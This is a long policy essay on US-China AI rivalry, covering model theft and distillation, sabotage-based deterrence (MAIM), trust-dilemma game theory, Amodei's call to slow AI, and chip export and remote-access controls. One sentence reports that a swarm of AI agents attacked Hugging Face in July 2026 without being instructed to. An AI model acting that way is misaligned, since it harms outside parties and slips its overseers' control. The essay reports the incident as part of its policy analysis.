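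This story is a narrative version of the 12-month example and has the same weakness. The size of the lead and the committee's fear of losing it are both invented, so the story can show how a theft might lead to disaster but not how likely that is. The committee was also free to stop in either version, and a longer lead might have made it more confident about continuing.

Better security also has drawbacks. It slows honest researchers down, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether a laboratory is behaving responsibly. It can also alarm the other side. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that a large American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

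That objection is stronger against racing for dominance than against securing the laboratories. There is no particular reason to expect theft to reassure Beijing, and a laboratory that cannot protect its weights from China's spies probably cannot protect them from criminals either. Most of the security measures would be sensible even if there were no race, but it doesn't follow that they make racing safe.

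### Deterrence through spying and sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume the opposite, that powerful states will be able to get into each other's projects, and argue that this could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had told Trump two months earlier that America must win "the AI War".

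*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, they would have good reason to stop it. They would first spy on the project to find out how far along it was. They could then sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider spoil a training run. If that failed, they could attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, missiles. Knowing this, no state would try to build such an AI. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers, and it calls on governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

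Unlike most American proposals, MAIM doesn't depend on the United States staying ahead. It also makes spying useful, since a state that can monitor its rival's project has less reason to attack out of panic.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious flaw, however. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack before a rival's model is finished, based on a judgement about how dangerous the model will be. American and Chinese analysts might disagree about how much danger justifies an attack, and a project can reach that level gradually. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, a rival might also have only weeks to notice and decide what to do.

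Spying is also hard to distinguish from sabotage while it is happening. Ben Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that hackers who enter a network to gather defensive intelligence look much like hackers preparing an attack. An American laboratory that found Chinese software on its training machines could not be sure whether the software was there to monitor its work, copy the model or damage it.

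Copying is the biggest difficulty for MAIM in a contest where theft is common. A state with good enough access to ruin a rival's model may prefer to steal it. Two states would then have the dangerous system that the threat of sabotage was supposed to keep anyone from building. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to protect weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. But if a laboratory is secure enough to keep out every state, its rivals can't see what it is building, and MAIM relies on their threats to restrain it. In *AI 2027*, American sabotage fails because of this kind of security.

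MAIM is probably more useful as a warning than as a policy. It gives good reason to expect that a state openly pursuing superintelligence would be attacked, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to keep rivals from escalating beyond spying.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the warning further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both should oppose a race, for three reasons. If China expects superintelligence to leave it defenceless, it has a strong incentive to attack before the United States finishes. A system powerful enough to defeat China would also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it. And even if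 they kept control, the few people in charge could have more power than a democracy can survive.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose a country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should hold back if p is at least one half.

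Theft makes mutual restraint harder. A country that promised restraint could steal its rival's work and race ahead in secret, at less cost than doing the research itself. If this raised the value of racing alone from 2 to 2.5, each country would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If the value rose above 3, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. Each discovered theft also lowers p, the probability each country assigns to the other holding back.

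The disagreement is about the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think it is low because the winner would probably lose control of its AI or provoke a war. An official who is confident of controlling the system will put it above 3, and the structure of the game can't prove him wrong. He will also point out that even if a race is bad, holding back while the other side races is the worst outcome in both dilemmas. Katzke and Futerman recommend a verified agreement instead, so their argument depends on how practical verification is.

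### Amodei on slowing down and theft

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had begun to help build its successors, which was speeding up progress, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

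According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. Theft would shrink that lead, so he treats it as a safety problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants stronger protection against model theft, measures against unauthorised distillation and tighter controls on chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting a lead "as large as possible".

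Amodei writes that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is only about half a year. By his reasoning, American companies could not slow down by nearly that much without a longer lead or a deal with Beijing. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claims that acting against distillation and the evasion of export controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just enough for the slowdown Amodei describes.

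That claim may be too optimistic. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not draw on American work. It builds on an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation narrows the gap by about six and a half months. That figure is probably too high, since it relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, which overstate what the leading laboratories gain. Even on ChinaTalk's figures, a complete end to copying would extend the American lead only to the bottom of Anthropic's range. According to NDTV, Amodei himself has said that China cannot catch up with the United States through distillation.

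ChinaTalk also disputes the rule that the American lead sets a fixed limit on how much the United States can slow down. If Chinese companies depend on American progress, they will slow down when it does, so the United States could regulate its own companies without losing much of the lead. Slowing down would then be safer the more Chinese companies rely on copying, so the campaign against distillation could make it more dangerous if it leads them to do without American models. Amodei would presumably answer that a longer lead is still better than a rival that depends on American models, because that dependence doesn't protect against the theft of an unreleased model.

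His own first step also creates a small risk of theft. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as internal risk teams. This access makes them useful, but it also means a foreign intelligence service could recruit from a larger group of people.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts". Amodei accepts nearly the same figures but still wants to slow down. They disagree mainly about whether the greater danger is a Chinese lead or an AI that its makers can't control.

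### Whether the accusations block an agreement

Amodei wants to slow AI down and to widen the lead over China. According to The Indian Express, he thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. The New Indian Express says his essay never resolves the tension between the two goals, but this argument does address it. He would start with narrow agreements, such as testing powerful models before release and banning AI assistance for biological weapons, and perhaps move on to a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

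Beijing reacted mainly to the essay's call to stay ahead. The writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state newspaper *Global Times* as calling the essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The proposal does look one-sided from China's position, since China would have to accept the controls now and trust the Americans to bargain when they are further ahead. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, from Eric Drexler's newsletter, describes the general problem that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other.

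The accusations of theft make this worse, but they have not prevented talks. American agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September 2026, and later that month the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking came 16 months after the United States charged five Chinese officers. An accusation may even help bring about an agreement by giving the two sides something specific to negotiate.

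Spying didn't prevent arms control in the Cold War. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 relied on spy satellites to count missiles, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Both governments accepted this kind of spying because they needed it to check compliance. Observing data centres might help verify an AI agreement in the same way, but stealing model weights could not.

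Verification is a larger obstacle to a mutual slowdown than theft. The New Indian Express notes that a satellite can count missile silos, but a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments fund technology that would let "mutually distrustful parties" check each other's compliance. Until it exists, neither government could be confident that the other had slowed down, even if there had been no theft. Trump has also rejected a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with theft.

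The New Indian Express describes another race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears. That outcome disappears if the laggard becomes more worried about a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. If the model is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Chinese developers could do more to bring about an agreement than denying them technology. But some of that evidence would reveal how the American systems work, and officials who regard Chinese companies as thieves will be reluctant to share it.

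Theft may do the most harm to a deal by reducing what the leader can offer in exchange. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, analyses pacts in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard, in return, gives up a dangerous line of work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly like this, offering help with civilian reactors to countries that renounce the bomb. If Chinese agencies could steal whatever they wanted from American laboratories, Washington would have little to offer in such a pact. Better security could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, provided that Washington was willing to trade some of what it had protected.

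## What copying and smuggling mean for export controls

A government can count chips and stop them at a port, which it cannot do with an idea or a model's answers. This is a large part of why Washington has relied on restricting chip exports to stay ahead of China in AI. Smuggling gives Chinese companies the restricted chips, and copying gives them some of the capabilities they would otherwise have needed those chips to develop.

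### The chip controls since 2022

The United States first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and to some of the equipment for making them, on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

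BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit in 2022 was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia made versions of its chips that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second and sold them to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these chips, the H800.

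In October 2023 BIS stopped using the rate at which chips exchange data as a criterion and adopted performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In January 2026, as Just Security notes, the Trump administration stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began deciding case by case. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, so the US was now prepared to let China buy a much better chip than one it had restricted nine months earlier.

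Other rules were meant to stop China from making its own AI chips. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that these chips need, and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

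BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for controlled American technology. A listed company can get around this by setting up a new, unlisted subsidiary, and the research company Kharon found Chinese technology companies doing so within weeks, according to Just Security. In response, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50% (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If one listed company owned 30% of a business and another owned 20%, the business would need licences too. But the US suspended the rule that November as part of its trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires.

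### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The highest-profile smuggling case, according to The Straits Times, is against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer. In 2026 the Justice Department charged him with helping send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Nvidia says it has strict compliance procedures. Prosecutors will have to prove to a jury that he broke the rules wilfully.

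Officials have offered much less public evidence about particular AI laboratories. In February, according to Just Security, a senior American official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's fastest chips. DeepSeek has said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but V3 is an older model. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, a White House official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Beijing has rejected the allegation, and Moonshot has not responded.

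The accusation against Moonshot could describe two different things. If somebody got the chips into Thailand by lying about who would use them, that was illegal. If a Thai data centre bought the chips lawfully and Moonshot rented time on them, the arrangement was probably legal at the time.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how renting chips became common. The October 2023 rule barred exporting advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting those chips to Chinese companies. BIS had also advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could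 apparently rent lawfully.

In May 2025 BIS warned data centres to be careful about some customers, though the warning fell well short of a ban. It said that using rented chips to train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

### The rule on overseas computing

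The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre anywhere that will give a Chinese company a significant amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also applies to companies from Macau and the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which include Russia, Iran and North Korea.

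A data centre that already has the chips and later starts renting them to such a company needs the licence itself. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Sellers therefore can't protect themselves by not asking. Jones Day also notes that the rule covers renting chips to train models for Chinese companies, which should stop a laboratory from paying someone abroad to do the training.

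BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so most of the rule's effects are still to come.

A "significant" amount means more than 12 million TPP, whether at one data centre or across several that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them could do these jobs in the following times:

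| Job | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training Kimi K3 once on 4 billion tokens of another model's answers | 6.7 × 10²² | Under 3 days |
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| Pre-training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens, using every weight | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Nearly 13 years |

A Chinese laboratory can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to train on Claude's answers, but far too little to pre-train a very large model. The rule also appears to let it rent just under the limit from each of several unlinked data centres. Computing power split this way would be of little use for a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering customers' questions.

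Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to a user or use that the rules don't allow. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The rule may be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide, as well as exports of chips. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was also unusual in stating that the rule was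 "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

### Megaspeed, Apex and the Entity List

On 23 November BIS moved to add seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company where Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of spying, used to work. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips but did not claim that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It also did not specify the products or their intended recipients, The Straits Times reported in *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E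 Asia on US trade blacklist*. The seven now need a licence for everything American export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse.

American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its sales records, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list a month later, and the Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation. Because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the blacklisting, the blacklisting probably had little effect on Megaspeed's direct supply, but it makes buying from anyone else harder.

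Megaspeed says it takes its legal duties "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to check its compliance, Global Times reported. Another of the seven, MSFusion, had already denied that Megaspeed owned any part of it. Singapore is separately investigating whether Megaspeed broke local law.

Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apex obtains computing power for Alibaba in Southeast Asia, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, another of the seven listed firms, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Alibaba's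 denial does not rule this out, because it could have used those chips without anyone diverting them. Renting them appeared to be legal until November.

### Controlling access to models as well as chips

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has testified that a shortage of advanced chips is "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". Just Security argues that distillation undermines chip controls, since a laboratory can collect from Claude what it would otherwise have needed chips to work out. On this view, the controls are incomplete unless they restrict access to models as well as chips.

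Copying weakens the chip controls but does not defeat them. Answers copied from another company's model can replace some of the computing that reinforcement learning requires. But copying has probably saved the companies that relied on it most only a few months, and it does not help them pre-train a large model or serve millions of customers.

It is also unclear what a control on access would look like. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would not have helped, because distillers never receive the weights and thieves would ignore the licence requirement. The November rule removed that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so the same rule that tightened access to chips also dropped Washington's only export control on the models themselves. If BIS's authority over rented chips is doubtful, its authority over a chatbot's answers would probably be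 at least as doubtful.

A volume limit like the one for chips would be easy to evade. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, and many honest programmers must use Claude more than that. BIS would have to require American companies to verify the identity of ordinary customers in every country, because resellers can operate from anywhere. Even then, someone with stolen credentials from a legitimate business might pass the check. Copying is a good reason for companies to check resellers and large groups of related accounts, and to share what they find, but a much weaker reason to require export licences for access to models.

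### Whether scarcity causes copying and smuggling

Critics argue that export controls partly cause the smuggling and copying that Washington punishes, because a company that can't buy chips will turn to smugglers and look for models to copy.

This is plainly true of smuggling, since nobody needs to smuggle chips they can buy legally. But it is a weak objection, because any ban creates a reward for breaking it. A ban can still be worthwhile if it makes chips scarcer and more expensive for its targets.

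The link between chip scarcity and copying is weaker. Laboratories with plenty of chips also distil, because a model's answers cost far less than expert work. Anthropic attributes about four-fifths of the exchanges in its September report to Alibaba, which reportedly used Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Thinking Machines, an American company that can buy any chip it can afford, reportedly trained on Kimi's output. If scarcity were the main cause, the laboratories with the fewest chips would probably copy most. Lifting the chip controls wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories from using false names to reach Anthropic's models, since Anthropic could still refuse to sell to them.

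In January 2026, the US became more willing to license exports of the H200, a much better chip. If scarcity drives copying, copying should then have fallen, but Anthropic reported far more of it in September than in February. The increase in reports is weak evidence that scarcity doesn't matter, because Chinese companies ordered few H200s, so the shortage hardly eased, and Anthropic may have got better at detecting distillation. Scarcity probably makes copying somewhat more attractive, particularly as a substitute for reinforcement learning, but there would be plenty of copying without scarcity.

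### Restricting both at once

Supporters of a tougher policy can use the same point to argue that chip controls and limits on copying reinforce each other. If a laboratory short of chips depends more on copied answers, blocking those answers hurts it more.

Whether they do depends on whether chips and answers can replace each other. Suppose a laboratory normally needs six months to produce its next model. If it can make up for missing answers with its own chips, and for missing chips with answers, losing either one might delay it by only a month. Losing both might delay it by six months, because it would have no substitute, so the second restriction would add five months. If the laboratory instead needs both, losing either would delay it by, say, four months. Without the chips, the answers are little use, so blocking them as well might add only another two weeks.

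Post-training looks like the first case and pre-training a flagship like the second. Adding limits on distillation to limits on chips should therefore mainly slow the smaller releases between flagships. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot fit this, but they are too recent and reported by too few sources to confirm it.

To benefit fully from restricting both, Washington would also have to stop nearly all the leading Chinese developers from distilling, because one that succeeds and publishes its weights can supply the others.

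### China's own chips and American influence

The chip industry objects that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei or design its own chips, and its purchases give Chinese chipmakers more money to improve. Alibaba is counting on its own chips to make up for the limits on remote access, according to The Business Times. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst whom Global Times interviewed, expects the listings to speed up Chinese investment in domestic chips.

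This is probably happening, but the controls' role in it is easy to overstate. Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers for years before October 2022 and would have wanted them to replace Nvidia eventually. The restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment also work against it by slowing the factories that the new demand is supposed to pay for.

Export controls also cost American companies money. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents them, says overseas customers provided more than 70% of their revenue in 2025, and warns that excessive controls could cost them important markets. That figure covers all foreign customers, of whom Chinese AI companies are a small part. There are also early signs of costs to data centres in Asia. The Business Times reported that they have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by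 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, though such a small fall could have other causes.

Influence is harder to measure. Washington can threaten to cut off Chinese companies while they depend on American chips, but each time it carries out the threat, it gives them another reason to find a different supplier. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, which suggests the agency already saw them as competing for customers outside China.

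How much these drawbacks matter depends on how soon AI reaches a decisive threshold. If that happens within three years, the quality of Chinese chips in ten years will hardly matter. If ordinary competition continues for decades, losing the Chinese market and convincing other countries that American suppliers are unreliable could be very expensive.

### Penalties for distillation, and China's response

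As of early December, Washington does not appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation itself. Before November 2026, BIS had last added to the Entity List in October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. That was four months before Anthropic published its first accusations. The November listings concern chips. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but BIS put it there for helping to modernise China's armed forces.

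Just Security proposes three stages. BIS would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. Listing them requires only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that they threaten American security or foreign policy. The president would then declare a national emergency over the copying of American models, bar American cloud companies from supplying the three laboratories with computing power for training, and freeze the assets of resellers and of the executives and engineers involved. If the laboratories kept copying, the president would cut them off from the American financial system. Each step would have conditions for lifting it, such as a verifiable promise to stop.

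The first stage would have limited effect. The three are Chinese companies, so sellers already need a licence to send them advanced chips, and since November have also needed one to rent them many of those chips abroad. A listing would mainly block sales of H200s, which Chinese companies have hardly been buying. Taking away chips is also an odd punishment for distillation, because a laboratory with fewer chips has more to gain from answers copied from other companies' models. Sanctions on resellers that use stolen payment cards would fit the offence much better. Those resellers are committing fraud whatever one thinks of distillation, and sanctions would make access more expensive for every laboratory that relies on them.

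In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would authorise sanctions for distillation, but there is no sign that it has become law. A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, was still pending in the autumn. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Beijing promised countermeasures after the September advisory on distillation and objected to the November rule, but its strongest known response to American controls came a year earlier. In October 2025, shortly after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Both governments suspended their measures under the truce. China supplies roughly 80% of several critical layers of humanoid robot hardware, including rare-earth magnets, according to The Straits Times,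 and its magnet restrictions have already affected Tesla's robot. The United States still has little capacity to separate the heavier rare earths. Washington therefore has to expect to lose more than chip sales if it imposes serious penalties for distillation.

### Whether the controls are fair

The official case for the controls is about security, not fairness. BIS argues that a foreign state could use rented chips to train models for cyber-espionage, disinformation or the design of weapons of mass destruction. The November rule supports this explanation because BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see, on the ground that they don't pose the same threat. A government trying to damage Chinese business in general would be unlikely to exempt one of its most profitable uses of AI.

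Other details fit the security explanation less well. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for strengthening national security laws, but also because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". American-owned data centres in Malaysia don't need the licences that their local competitors do. They may be easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them an advantage. The terms for selling the H200 to China are the hardest to explain on security grounds. Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the proceeds, but taking a share of the revenue doesn't make the chip less dangerous.

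Beijing's charge that Washington wants a monopoly on computing power is partly right. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute, and the controls help preserve that share. But a monopolist wants to sell to everyone at a high price, and the controls stop Nvidia from selling to some of its keenest customers. Washington seems to want a lead over China more than monopoly profits.

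The other Chinese complaint, that BIS punishes companies for presumed risks instead of proven violations, deserves more sympathy. A government may reasonably refuse to sell a dangerous product to a buyer it doesn't trust, even without a conviction. But the refusal shows only distrust, so the listing of Apex isn't evidence that Alibaba cheated. Listed companies also have few ways to contest a listing. In October a federal judge sided with Alibaba against the Pentagon, which had accused it of supporting the Chinese military, and blocked some of the restrictions that followed. Alibaba will find the Entity List harder to challenge, because the export control statute exempts BIS from much of the law that people normally use to sue federal agencies.

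BIS's position is hardest to defend when it applies the ban on renting retroactively. It now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review, but its own guidance had suggested otherwise, and the November rule describes the restrictions as new. At a minimum, the first of the four meanings of fairness requires that people can find out the rules before they act. A company that rented chips in Johor in 2025 on a lawyer's advice therefore didn't cheat, even if BIS later decided that the rental was illegal.

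The controls are a poorly targeted remedy for copying. They restrict every company based in China, including those not accused of distillation, and they do not compensate Anthropic or OpenAI. They make more sense as a decision not to supply a rival, a right Beijing also claims when it restricts rare earths. BIS could keep that policy and remove much of the unfairness by enforcing the ban on renting only from 19 November onward, and by giving each company it lists a summary of the evidence and a deadline for BIS to consider its reply.
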